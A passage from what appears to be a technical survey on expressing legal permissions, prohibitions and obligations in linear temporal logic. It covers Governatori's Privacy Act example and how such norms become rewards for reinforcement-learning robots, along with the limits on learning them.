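Sometimes whether a licence is in force depends on earlier events. Gorin and colleagues discuss a rule against driving without a licence. Forbidding people to drive before they get a licence is not enough, since they may lose it again. FormaLex therefore keeps a variable that becomes true when the person gets a licence and false when they lose it, and the rule forbids driving while the variable is false. Gorin and colleagues say that doing this with a formula alone amounts to counting parentheses and can be very hard or impossible, depending on the logic. For one licence that nobody can hold twice,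 however, LTL is sufficient. With v for driving, g for getting the licence and r for losing it, the rule is

(¬v W g) ∧ G(r → (¬v W g))

The first part forbids driving before the first licence, and the second forbids it after each loss until the person gets a new licence. If someone can hold any number of licences at once and may drive as long as one is left, the rule requires an unlimited count, which LTL can't express.

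Fiadeiro and Maibaum derive safety properties from permissions, whereas the common mapping pairs safety with prohibitions. The closed default, which forbids every act that is not permitted, may explain the difference. Under this default, a complete list of permissions also determines what is prohibited, so it describes the same safety property as a complete list of prohibitions. If unlisted acts are allowed instead, the list of permissions excludes nothing and determines no safety property.

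Even under the closed default, a single permission excludes no trace. The rule that forbids everything else excludes traces, and the permission limits what that rule excludes. In Fiadeiro and Maibaum's result, the safety property comes from a whole structure of permissions, so the result is compatible with the argument that no LTL formula states a permission.

Licensing requires the designer to anticipate every harmless act. If the list covers driving along corridors and riding in lifts but not standing still, a robot that stops to let a patient pass breaks the rules. The formula also provides no way to distinguish an act that the hospital considered and rejected from one that nobody thought of.

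### Permissions as duties of another party

Some permissions require another party to cooperate. Gorin and colleagues note that "the user may print the displayed listing", in a software specification, is an obligation on the software. The software must offer the option and print the listing if the user chooses it. The user never has to print anything, but a program without a print function does not meet the specification.

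Azzopardi and Pace (2024), in *Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata*, define permissions in this way for contracts between several parties. A timed contract automaton is a finite automaton with clocks, whose states list the norms in force. Its input is a log of each party's actions and their times. The log also includes attempts that failed. Each norm has a time window and its own condition for violation:

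- A prohibition is violated when the party performs the act during the window.
- An obligation is violated when the window has passed and the party has not performed the act.
- A permission is violated when the party attempts the act during the window and fails.

Suppose Alice has paid a music service for permission to download a song between 8 and 10 o'clock. If she tries at 9 and the download fails, the service has violated her permission. If o means "it is between 8 and 10 o'clock" and a means "Alice tries to download the song and fails", the service's duty is G(o → ¬a), which is also a safety property. This is consistent with the claim that nobody can violate a permission by using or not using it, because here the service commits the violation by failing to provide the download.

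G(o → ¬a) still omits half of the permission. It requires the service to cooperate but leaves open whether Alice breaks a rule by downloading. A contract could require the service to complete every download and also forbid Alice to start one. The two formulas are consistent, since a trace on which she never tries satisfies both. Azzopardi and Pace would still count this as a conflict, because the contract permits and forbids the same act at the same time.

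Azzopardi and Pace define conflict strictly. An obligation to act between times 0 and 10 conflicts with a prohibition on the same act between times 0 and 5, even though the party can comply with both by acting at time 7. They acknowledge that a more lenient definition would also be useful, but chose this one because it gives the drafter more information about the contract.

The automata also specify how long a norm lasts. An ephemeral norm ends when the automaton leaves the state that lists it, while a persistent norm can remain in force afterwards. A robot's permission to use the lift while in delivery mode would be ephemeral, whereas Alice's permission should persist whatever else she does on the website. To find conflicts, Azzopardi and Pace convert persistent norms into ephemeral ones by adding states that record which norms are still active. The number of states can grow exponentially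 with the number of norms, so explicitly tracking permissions takes a lot of computation here too.

### Permissions that run out

In Azzopardi and Pace's system, performing the required act ends an obligation, but a permission remains in force after use, so Alice can download repeatedly until her permitted period ends. Many real permissions allow only one use, and then it matters which permission each use consumes.

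Suppose the service gives Alice one download between 8 and 10 and another between 9 and 11. She downloads a song at 9:30, when both permissions are available, and wants a second song at 10:30.

| What the 9:30 download uses up | What is left at 10:30 | May she download again? |
|---|---|---|
| the first permission | the second | yes, once |
| the second permission | nothing, since the first ended at 10 | no |
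| neither | the second | yes, as often as she likes until 11 |

If each permission is for one use, the best rule for Alice is that each download uses up the available permission that ends first. This leaves her with the one that lasts longer, which she can use whenever she could still have used the other. Under this rule, she complies if she makes no downloads outside the period from 8 to 11, at most one before 9, at most one after 10, and at most two in total. This is a safety property, and LTL can express it if time advances in fixed steps. An automaton or a reward machine can also express it by recording the remaining permissions in its states.

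The formula makes sense only if Alice is forbidden to download without a permission. Otherwise, using up a permission would not change what she may do. A one-time permission is therefore a licence that ends when it is used.

The contract may not use the rule that is best for Alice. If the service owes her $10 for failing to honour the first permission and $20 for the second, a failed attempt at 9:30 could cost it $10, $20 or $30, depending on whether it has violated the first permission, the second or both. Two permissions to use a machine for half an hour also may not amount to permission for a full hour, since the machine may have to cool down in between. A formalization has to settle such questions explicitly, because stating "Alice may download a song" twice does not show whether she has one permission or two.

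The table compares the approaches, with two rows for permissions that involve another party or run out.

| Device | Example | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | G(¬b → ¬l) | the permission's effect on a contrary norm | the permission as a separate rule that someone can repeal |
| Branching time | AG(b → EX l) | whether the act is possible | whether the act is permitted, unless the logic also marks allowed actions |
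| Compliant trace | some trace satisfies ψ ∧ F l | whether the rules leave room for the act at some time | the difference between explicit permission and silence |
| Licence | G(l → (b ∨ k)) | the limits that a complete list of permissions sets | the freedom to do harmless things that no rule mentions |
| Duty of another party | G(o → ¬a) | the holder's protection against a failed attempt | whether the holder breaks a rule by acting |
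| One-time permission | at most one download per permission | how much of the permission is left | any effect on compliance if the act needs no permission |

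## Can linear temporal logic handle a statute that contains all three kinds of norm?

The norms in a statute often depend on each other. A permission in one section can lift a prohibition in another, and a duty can arise because someone has broken a rule. To argue that LTL might not be suitable for real-life norms, Governatori wrote a fictional Privacy Act with links of this kind. He based it on Australian privacy legislation from 2012, which has sections with the same logical structure. In plain words, the Act has three sections:

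1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order that authorizes it.
2. If someone has collected personal information illegally, destroying it before accessing it is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines the two kinds of information so that nothing counts as both.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the illegal collection but does not make it permitted, since a permitted collection would need no excuse. The company has therefore still broken Section 3, which forbids it to collect medical information.

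Governatori showed the Act and the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate lawyers, high court judges and law professors. They all agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. He calls this check "pseudo empirical" because only a court, or another body with the power to interpret the Act, could truly confirm the result. His critics also accept the result, so the check does little to settle their dispute with him, which is about whether LTL can produce it.

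The case depends on the difference between full and weak compliance. A trace is fully compliant if it violates no norm, and weakly compliant if it violates at least one but compensates for every violation. If the company had collected only personal information and then destroyed it unread, it would have been weakly compliant. A compliance formula is true only of fully compliant traces.

Section 2 resembles a contrary-to-duty obligation, an obligation that comes into force because another norm has been violated. Logicians usually write such an obligation as the pair "p is obligatory" and "if p is false, q is obligatory". Governatori points out that the second half doesn't mention a violation. Applied to the Act, that half would oblige a company to destroy personal information merely because the company had collected it, even if it did so under a court order. He therefore makes the duty to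 destroy the information depend on a violation.

### Governatori's four formulas

Let a mean "the company collects personal information", b "it destroys that information unread", c "a court order authorizes the collection" and d "it collects medical information". Governatori translates prohibition as G ("always not") and permission as F ("eventually"). He adds an operator, ⊗, for compensation. The formula ¬a ⊗ b is true if the company never collects personal information, or if it collects some and destroys it unread, either then or later.

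| | Formula | Intended rule | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬c → (¬a ⊗ b) | without an order, collecting personal information is forbidden, but destroying it compensates | without an order, the company never collects personal information, or collects some and destroys it |
| N2 | c → F a | with an order, collecting personal information is permitted | with an order, the company collects personal information at some time |
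| N3 | G ¬a → G ¬d | if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information |
| N4 | F a → F d | if collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | if the company collects personal information at some time, it also collects medical information at some time |

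All four formulas must be true in every state. On the disputed trace, there is never a court order:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | nothing | a, d | b | nothing |

This trace satisfies all four formulas:

- N1 is true at steps 0 and 1 because the company destroys the information at step 2. It is true from step 2 onwards because the company collects nothing more.
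- N2 requires nothing, since c is never true.
- N3 requires nothing at steps 0 and 1, because the company collects personal information at step 1 and so G ¬a is false. From step 2 onwards, G ¬a and G ¬d are both true.
- N4 is true at steps 0 and 1 because the company collects medical information at step 1. From step 2 onwards, F a is false.

Yet the company has broken the rule on medical information. N3 should have detected this, but G ¬a means that the company does not collect personal information, rather than that it is forbidden to do so. When the company violates section 1, G ¬a is false, so the ban in section 3 does not apply.

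The formulas also give the wrong result for some traces that the Act tolerates:

| What the company does | Result under the Act | Result under N1 to N4 |
|---|---|---|
| has no order and collects nothing | fully compliant | all true |
| gets an order and never uses it | fully compliant | N2 is false |
| has no order, collects personal information and destroys it | weakly compliant | N4 is false |
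| has no order, collects both kinds and destroys the personal information | violating | all true |
| has no order and collects only medical information | violating | N3 is false |

The translation fails badly, as the third and fourth rows show. A company that illegally collects personal information and destroys it violates N4, but it would satisfy all four formulas if it also illegally collected medical information.

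N1 has another fault if a court order can arrive partway through a trace. Its condition that there is no order applies only to the present step, but its ban on collection applies to all later steps too. Suppose the company has no order at step 0, gets one at step 1 and then collects personal information lawfully. N1 is still false at step 0 unless the company destroys what it has collected.

### Three formulas for three classes of trace

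Alechina and colleagues reply that these results count against the translation, not LTL. They write a formula for each class of trace instead of translating the norms one by one. The first formula below is equivalent to theirs but slightly shorter.

| Class of trace | Formula | Safety | Liveness | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(c ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬d)) | yes | no | no |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬c ∧ a) ∧ G((¬c ∧ a) → F b) ∧ G(¬c → ¬d) | no | no | no |
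| Violating | F(¬c ∧ (d ∨ (a ∧ ¬F b))) | no | yes | no |

Every trace is either violating, weakly compliant or fully compliant, and no trace is more than one of these. In a trace that is not violating, the company never collects medical information without an order, and it destroys the personal information after every illegal collection. Such a trace is weakly compliant if it contains at least one illegal collection and fully compliant if it contains none.

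On the disputed trace, the company collects both kinds of information without an order at step 1. The trace is neither fully nor weakly compliant, because G(¬c → ¬d) is false. It is violating because ¬c ∧ d is true at step 1. The destruction at step 2 makes no difference, which agrees with the lawyers.

Full compliance is a safety property, since a single collection without an order rules it out for good. Weak compliance is harder to classify because it combines three requirements:

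- F(¬c ∧ a) is a guarantee property, which one illegal collection of personal information is enough to satisfy.
- G((¬c ∧ a) → F b) is a liveness property, because the company can always destroy the information later.
- G(¬c → ¬d) is a safety property, because nothing can undo an illegal collection of medical information.

The combination belongs to none of the three classes. It is not liveness, because a company that has illegally collected medical information can never become weakly compliant. It is not safety, because a company that never collects anything fails the first requirement without producing a bad prefix. It is not a guarantee property, because a company can always commit another violation.

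The third formula is a liveness property because, after any finite sequence of events, the company can still violate the Act by collecting medical information without an order. It is not a guarantee property because the company can also violate the Act by never destroying the personal information, and no finite record can show that it never will. An auditor can therefore prove that the company has broken section 3, but not that it has failed to make up for breaking section 1.

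This last result comes from the lack of a deadline. Alechina and colleagues remark that a real law would set a time limit for destroying the information. The violating traces would then form a guarantee property, and the auditor could prove every violation. Alechina and colleagues also suggest replacing b with "the company does not read the data until it has destroyed it", which is an until formula. Reading the data before destroying it would then be a definite violation even without a time limit.

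A statute may also need more than one grade of weak compliance. The 2018 version of the reply, in the Journal of Applied Logics, describes a customer who must pay an invoice within 7 days. A customer who misses that deadline must pay with 5% interest within 15 days, and one who misses the second deadline must pay with 10% interest within a month. This gives two grades of weak compliance, one for each late payment. Because every stage has a deadline, a month is enough to classify any customer.

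The two sides agree about compensation. If there is never a court order, requiring N1 in every state is equivalent to G(a → F b), and the second requirement for weak compliance becomes the same formula. An LTL formula can therefore express a duty that depends on a violation, even though it does not contain the word "duty". The permission in section 3 causes more difficulty.

### What happened to the permission

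Section 3 forbids the collection of medical information unless collecting personal information is permitted. The corresponding formula is G(¬c → ¬d), which forbids it unless there is a court order. To get from one to the other, Alechina and colleagues had to work out three things:

1. Section 1 permits the collection of personal information when there is a court order.
2. Nothing else in the Act permits it. In particular, destroying the information under section 2 only excuses the collection.
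3. "Collecting personal information is permitted" can therefore be replaced by "there is a court order".

People decide the disputed case in the second step, before anyone writes a formula. This supports Governatori's objection that people have to do the legal reasoning first.

One could instead try to compute the permission by checking whether some compliant trace contains the act. Suppose there is never a court order. No fully compliant trace contains a collection of personal information, so the check gives the correct result that collection is not permitted. But if the check also accepts weakly compliant traces, these include one in which the company collects the information and destroys it. Collecting personal information then counts as permitted, so section 3 would also allow the company to collect medical information.

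Governatori traces his paradox to this mistake. A state with a compensated violation is still legal in a sense, so if an act counts as permitted whenever it occurs in some legal state, the violation is permitted too. He says the paradox is easy to reproduce in standard deontic logic and conjectures that it affects every logic that defines permission this way. The check avoids the problem if it uses only fully compliant traces, but someone still has to run it before writing the formula for section 3.

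### A second ground of permission

A change in the law shows more clearly how much this matters. Suppose the legislature adds a section with the rule "if e, then collecting personal information is permitted", where e means "there is a health emergency". Section 3 doesn't change, but it now allows companies to collect medical information during emergencies too.

All three formulas have to change, because c must become c ∨ e wherever it occurs. There are five places: one in the formula for full compliance, three in the one for weak compliance and one in the one for violations. The formula for full compliance, for example, becomes

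G(c ∨ e ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬d))

Governatori's translation needs one new formula, e → F a, and one change to N1, where ¬c becomes ¬c ∧ ¬e. N3 and N4 stay the same because they refer to the collection of personal information, not the court order. His formulas therefore follow the structure of the Act more closely, although they give the wrong results.

A careful engineer could reduce the work by introducing a label m for "collecting personal information is permitted". The three formulas would use m instead of c, and a separate formula would define it:

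G(m ↔ c)

After the amendment, the engineer would only have to replace this definition with G(m ↔ (c ∨ e)). The number of formulas that change therefore depends partly on how the engineer writes them, and three changes are not evidence of a limit on what LTL can express.

But the engineer still has to replace a formula, even though the legislature only added a rule. Keeping the old definition next to the new one would exclude every trace with an emergency and no court order. Writing the grounds as separate formulas, G(c → m) and G(e → m), doesn't work either, because they allow traces in which the permission m holds without an order or an emergency. LTL needs an explicit statement that the listed grounds are the only ones. Governatori's preferred kind of logic uses defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless there are reasons against them. There, the ban applies unless a rule makes an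 exception, so the engineer can add a new exception as a separate rule.

A more limited amendment would take more thought. Suppose the new section permits the collection of personal information in an emergency but adds that this does not count as permission for the purposes of section 3. The formula for full compliance then has to treat the two kinds of information separately:

G((c ∨ e ∨ ¬a) ∧ (c ∨ ¬d))

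In the original formulas, c sometimes represents a court order as an exception to section 1 and sometimes the permission that section 3 refers to. The formulas don't distinguish the two uses, so whoever amends them has to consult the Act.

### What each side established

Governatori showed that translating prohibition as "always not" and permission as "eventually" gives the wrong results for a realistic statute. He acknowledges that this shows only that one formalization fails, not that LTL cannot represent the case. If representing a law only means sorting conduct into legal and illegal, his Act does not show that a formalism needs permissions, because the three formulas sort the traces correctly without them.

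Alechina and colleagues showed that LTL can sort the traces correctly once someone has worked out what the Act permits. They did not show that LTL can represent the permission itself, and the theorem of Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni gives a reason to doubt that it can. Alechina and colleagues also used a small example, with four facts and one ground of permission. In a larger legal code, a permission may depend on several others, and working out what is permitted, which their formulas leave out, would be a larger share of the work.

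Which result matters more depends on the task. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime* covers organizations that check their audit logs against privacy policies, and is motivated by two US laws on health and financial information. When checking a log against a fixed policy, it may be enough to separate compliant traces from noncompliant ones correctly. But a legislator who wants to know what a new exception would permit needs the rules themselves.

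### Comparisons of temporal and deontic languages

Researchers studying business processes had encountered the same trade-off before this dispute. *On the Formal Specification of Regulatory Compliance* (Elgammal, Turetken and colleagues, 2011) compared LTL, the branching-time logic CTL and Formal Contract Language, a deontic language with defeasible rules, by trying to write seven requirements for a bank's loan approvals in each. LTL and CTL, with extensions for real time, could each express five of the seven, and Formal Contract Language could express four.

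Only the deontic language could express the requirement closest to the Privacy Act. Under this requirement, a supervisor must check the customer's creditworthiness for loans above one million euros. If the supervisor fails to do so, the system must open a special file. If that fails too, the system must notify the manager, and a clerk is then permitted to do the check. The requirement combines an obligation, two stages of repair and a permission. LTL could express that the manager must check a loan before approving it, which the deontic language could not because it lacked suitable temporal operators.

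Under another requirement, a customer can check the status of a loan request infinitely often until the bank notifies her. Elgammal and colleagues count this as a success for LTL, but they treat it as a fairness property, under which a constantly possible event must occur infinitely often. This turns the customer's option into something that has to happen, much as N2 does with the court order. So part of LTL's score depends on a doubtful translation of a permission.

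Elgammal and colleagues preferred temporal logic overall, although they found that neither LTL nor CTL could express permission. They preferred it mainly because it had mature verification tools, and an LTL checker can usually produce a counterexample that helps the user find the violation. The deontic language was better at handling exceptions and detecting inconsistent rules.

Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, applied the argument against LTL to business processes, again with an example based on real-life norms. Governatori later repeated the general claim in a talk. According to the abstract in ACSW's *Professor Guido Governatori*, temporal logic either misses some aspects of normative reasoning or produces results that conflict with the law. The three formulas for the Privacy Act have the first problem, since they give the right results but leave out the reasoning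 about permission.

Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compliance*, connect LTL to a rule-based method called SCIFF. Its rules generate expectations about which events should or should not happen, and a program compares these with a trace, the record of what did happen. For example, a rule might require a delivery within ten time units of an order, with no cancellation in between. Chesani and colleagues prove that every LTL formula can be translated into such rules without changing which traces comply. They do not offer a translation in the other direction, because the two languages differ too much in what they can express.

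The proof concerns only the division of traces, and Chesani and colleagues explicitly leave aside obligations and other normative concepts. Translating the three Privacy Act formulas into SCIFF would therefore preserve their results but would not restore the permission that section 3 refers to. After translation, the program that applies the rules may also never finish. To avoid this, Chesani and colleagues suggest using a smaller part of LTL or working with finite traces. Finite traces suit business processes, which normally end.

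## What reward can be generated from a prohibition or an obligation?

A compliance formula is true or false of a whole infinite trace, but a learning agent needs a reward at every step. Designers therefore use an automaton to assign these rewards. The formula determines which traces the automaton accepts, but the designer still has to choose the size of the rewards and sometimes whether to reward compliance or penalize violation. Those choices can make an agent break a norm or treat it as more urgent than it is.

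### From formula to automaton to reward

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set out a procedure that works for any LTL formula:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton.
2. Run the automaton alongside the environment. Whenever the robot moves, the automaton reads the labels of its state and moves too.
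3. Attach rewards to the automaton's moves.
4. Train the robot on pairs of states, as with any reward machine. Bozkurt and colleagues use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and corrects it after every step.

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) tracks the automaton's current state while the agent explores, so the learner doesn't have to list all the pairs in advance.

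The first step is hard because the automaton has to follow the trace without knowing the future. For F G c, "the robot eventually stays in the corridor for good", nobody can tell from the past whether the robot has just entered the corridor for the last time. Bozkurt and colleagues use automata that rely on a guess. The agent chooses, as an extra action, when the automaton moves to a part that accepts only corridor states from then on. A wrong guess spoils the run, but the agent can guess differently in the next one. Deterministic Rabin automata need no guesses, but Hasanbeig and colleagues warn that their size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

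The four patterns below need no guesses. The designer chooses the positive numbers b and c. Initially, p is false, and every transition not listed gives a reward of 0.

| Formula | States of the automaton | Transition with a reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬p | clean, violated | from clean to violated, on reading p | −c |
| F p | open, done | from open to done, on reading p | +b |
| p within 5 steps | a countdown from 5 to 1, met, missed | from 1 to missed, on a fifth step without p | −c |
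| G F p | a single state | the loop on reading p | +b every time |

The rewards a designer can give depend on whether the formula has good or bad prefixes. A violation of G ¬p has a bad prefix, so the designer can give a penalty when it occurs, but compliance has no good prefix, so there is no point at which to give a completion bonus. F p allows a completion bonus but no penalty for violation. The deadline version has both kinds of prefix, so the designer could equally have given a bonus on the transition to "met". G F p has neither. Its automaton can only mark the transitions that must occur infinitely often, called accepting transitions, and the designer rewards each one, although none of them establishes that the formula is satisfied or violated.

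A designer who prefers to reward compliance with G ¬p can give the robot a small reward r for every step before the first violation. If the robot violates the prohibition, it loses all later rewards, which are worth r/(1 − γ) at that moment, where γ is the discount factor. On an endless run, this has the same effect as a penalty of that size. If the run ends when the robot reaches its goal, the two differ, because the robot can collect more rewards by taking longer to get there.

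### The price of a forbidden shortcut

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 for a delivery and the discount factor is 0.9. It can cut through the isolation ward, entering on step 2 and delivering on step 4, or go around and deliver on step 6.

| Route | Value of the delivery | Value of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| through the ward | 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 | −0.9c |
| around the ward | 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.90 | 0 |

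The robot goes around only if 7.29 − 0.9c is less than 5.90, so the penalty c must exceed about 1.54. With a penalty of 1, a perfectly trained robot breaks the rule every time.

The formula G ¬w contains no such number. The threshold comes from the rest of the problem:

- If the delivery is worth 100, the threshold is 15.4.
- If the detour takes ten steps instead of six, it is about 3.80.
- If there is no way around, it is 8.1, and above that the robot stays where it is and delivers nothing.

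On this floor, a penalty above 8.1 is therefore enough to make the robot take a detour of any length. But if the shortcut only passes the ward's open door, and the robot slips inside on step 2 with a probability of 1 in 10, the expected penalty falls to a tenth, and c must exceed 15.4 to make the robot go around. At 1 in 1,000, c must exceed about 1,540. No fixed penalty makes the robot choose the safer route in every building, because the shortcut still has the higher expected return when the risk is small enough.

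Kasenberg and Scheutz let their vacuum-cleaning robot suspend a norm for a step, with a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The weights are 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking over people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for preventing injuries. Penalties are discounted over time. If the discount factor were 0.99, neglecting the cleaning forever would incur a total penalty of 100, less than the 200 for suspending the damage norm once at the start.

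### An obligation that costs something to perform

Now suppose the robot has to file a report, which costs it 1 whenever it does so, and that it has no other task. The discount factor is still 0.9. The robot's best plan depends on how the designer rewards the duty:

| Reward | Best plan |
|---|---|
| a penalty for violation, with no deadline | never file |
| a bonus above 1 for filing, with no deadline | file on step 1 |
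| a penalty above 1 if the report is missing after step 5 | file on step 5 |

In the first case the duty is F p, which has no bad prefix, so the penalty is never applied, even if it is a million. Filing gives a reward of −1 and waiting gives 0, so the robot waits forever and violates the duty.

With a bonus b, filing on step t is worth 0.9ᵗ⁻¹(b − 1). If b is greater than 1, this is largest at t = 1, so the robot files at once. If b is less than 1, it never files. Filing at once complies with the duty, but the duty doesn't require it, since F p is also true if the robot files next year. If the robot also had a delivery to make, it might put off the delivery to collect the bonus sooner.

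With the deadline, filing on step t lowers the robot's return by 0.9ᵗ⁻¹, which falls from 1 on step 1 to about 0.66 on step 5. Missing the deadline lowers it by about 0.66c. If c is greater than 1, the robot waits until step 5 and then files.

Waiting until the last moment is risky if an attempt can fail. Suppose each attempt reduces the reward by 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8. The robot now makes a single attempt on step 5 if the penalty is between 1.25 and about 1.94. A penalty of 3 makes it start on step 4, so that it can try again if the first attempt fails. It starts on step 3 only if the penalty exceeds about 5.8. The size of the penalty determines the robot's safety margin, which the formula doesn't specify either.

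Bonuses have another weakness when the agent can trigger the obligation itself. Dargasz sketches a reward for the robot on the bridge that includes −1 for pushing a person into the water and +1 once it has rescued everyone. With a discount factor of 0.99, pushing someone in and completing the rescue five steps later is worth about −0.05, so the robot has no reason to do it. But if a designer who cared more about rescues doubled the rescue reward to +2, the same sequence would be worth about 0.90. A penalty for drownings would not create this incentive, because the robot would gain nothing from a rescue that it made necessary.

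### Why discounting can favour the less reliable policy

In an uncertain environment, the natural aim is to maximize the probability that the trace satisfies the formula. Discounted rewards can rank policies differently from this probability, even when the robot has no other task and no costs.

For F d, suppose the reward for a delivery is 1 and there are two routes. One delivers on step 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck forever. The other always delivers, but on step 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is 0.72 for the first route and 0.39 for the second, so the robot takes the route that fails one time in five. The reliable route has the higher return only if the discount factor is above about 0.972. A designer who knows the building can calculate this threshold, but reinforcement learning is meant for environments that the designer doesn't know.

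Prohibitions have the same problem. Let the penalty for entering the ward be 1 and the discount factor 0.99. A policy that enters the ward on step 1 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never, has an expected return of −0.2. A policy that always enters it on step 200 has a return of about −0.14, so the robot chooses the certain violation because its later penalty is discounted more.

For G F d, discounted reward can rank policies wrongly even when the discount factor is close to 1. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that reaches an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a half chance of reaching one on every step and a half chance of never reaching any. The first is better because it always satisfies the formula, which requires infinitely many deliveries but doesn't specify how often they must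 come. Suppose the robot earns 1 per delivery and the discount factor is 0.99. The first policy is then worth about 9.6, while the second is worth 100 if it succeeds and so 50 on average. Raising the discount factor doesn't reverse the order, because the risky policy makes five times as many deliveries on average.

Formulas with alternatives cause a different problem. Hahn and colleagues describe a robot on a square of four cells. It starts in one corner, must never enter the opposite corner, and must eventually stay forever in either of the other two cells. When it moves, chance decides whether it goes horizontally or vertically. Moving once and then staying put always satisfies the formula. But an earlier method, by Sadigh and colleagues, derives a separate reward from each alternative, so the robot trains on a reward for only one of the two cells. If it lands in the other cell, it moves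 again and may enter the forbidden corner. When both directions are equally likely, its chance of satisfying the formula falls from 1 to 2/3.

### Remedies for endless obligations

Hahn and colleagues fix this by rewarding the agent for satisfying the formula instead of for each accepting transition. They add a final state, the only one that gives a reward, and send the agent there with a small probability 1 − ζ at each accepting transition. An agent that keeps taking accepting transitions is certain to reach the final state eventually. In the delivery example, the reliable policy reaches it with probability 1 and the risky policy with probability 0.5, so the reliable policy now correctly ranks higher.

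They prove that every ζ above some threshold gives an optimal policy. The threshold depends on how many accepting transitions a run can collect before it settles down, and on the gap between the best policy and the next best. Both depend on the environment.

One of their experiments shows why ζ has to be high in practice. The agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has many accepting transitions but ends where there are none. The second has none until it reaches a loop where they recur forever, so only the second satisfies the formula. With low values of ζ, the agent rated the two chains equally and mixed them, so it satisfied the formula half the time. It chose the second chain consistently only when ζ was close to 1.

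A high ζ makes learning slow. With ζ = 0.99, a robot that delivers every ten steps needs 1,000 steps on average to reach its first reward. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that rewards come so late that training needs long episodes, and they propose a modified reward to reduce the delay. Bozkurt and colleagues add that without proper discounting, Q-learning may settle on wrong values. For example, if all its estimates start at 1, nothing lowers them.

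Their own remedy uses two discount factors. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In every other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which is much closer to 1. Time spent between accepting states therefore reduces a policy's value very little. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the reliable delivery policy has a value of about 0.92 and the risky one 0.5. As both factors approach 1, with γ approaching 1 faster, the value of a policy approaches its probability of satisfying the formula.

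Another approach is to maximize the average reward per step over an endless run instead of the discounted sum. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that this works if the reward comes from a reward machine. Its example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. A reward without memory cannot express this, because a car that visits once and then stays away has the same long-run average as one that never visits. A reward machine that counts visits can give a reward of 1 per step as long as the count is one.

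Averaging the reward also removes the false urgency of the completion bonus. If the machine gives a reward of 1 per step once the robot files its report, the average is 1 whether the robot files today or next year, just as F p is true in both cases. Any reward the robot loses by filing also disappears from the average. But the robot then has no reason to file soon.

The result requires a more powerful reward machine than the one used so far, which reads only state labels. The machine in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* also reads states and actions, because it has to recognize loops in the environment that keep the formula satisfied. An earlier negative result shows that no translation using labels alone preserves the best policies in every environment. No such translation exists for discounted rewards either. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular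 and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues the work on average rewards for tasks that never end.

One can also change the logic. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) puts discount factors into the temporal operators, so the degree to which a formula is satisfied depends on when events happen. The reward then matches the formula, but, unlike in standard LTL, delay affects how well an obligation is satisfied.

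### What a learner can guarantee

The remedies identify the right policy in principle. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin ask whether an agent can be confident that it has found this policy after a finite amount of training. They require the learned policy's probability of satisfying the formula to be within ε of the best possible, with confidence 1 − δ, for any chosen ε and δ. The number of training steps may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and must not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

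They prove that this is possible if and only if the formula is both a safety and a guarantee property, which means a fixed number of steps always settles whether a trace satisfies it. For these formulas, they reduce the problem to earning rewards over a fixed number of steps, which an existing learning algorithm can solve with the required guarantee.

A robot facing two unmarked doors can illustrate their argument for the other formulas. One door leads to the pharmacy and the other to the isolation ward, and the robot can't come back from either. Both doors stick, and each try opens the chosen door with probability p. The robot must eventually reach the pharmacy. It is certain to succeed if it always tries the pharmacy door and certain to fail if it always tries the other. If neither door opened during training, the robot can only guess which one to try.

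To have confidence 1 − δ, with δ below one half, the robot needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) tries. For 90% confidence, that is 161 tries if p is 0.01 and about 1,600 if p is 0.001. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number of tries fixed in advance is enough.

A plain "never" is no easier to learn. If the norm is to stay out of the ward, the same doors pose the same problem, and Yang, Littman and Carbin use this as an example. The prohibition is hard to learn, even though every breach is visible, because it covers an endless future. Suppose one door opens on one try in a million. Training will probably not reveal which door it is, yet a robot that keeps trying it forever will enter the ward with certainty. Over a shift of 1,000 steps, the risk is only about 0.1%, so even choosing that door is nearly optimal.

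| Norm | Settled within a fixed number of steps? | Learnable with the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| never enter the ward | no | no |
| stay out of the ward for the first 100 steps | yes | yes |
| deliver the medicine at some time | no | no |
| deliver the medicine within 5 steps | yes | yes |
| deliver within 5 steps of every order, forever | no | no |

The dividing line therefore runs through both prohibitions and obligations.

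Yang, Littman and Carbin also tested existing algorithms, including those of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose sharply. Still, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that an agent can learn optimal policies for every LTL formula in the limit, though nobody can tell at any finite point how close its policy is to optimal.

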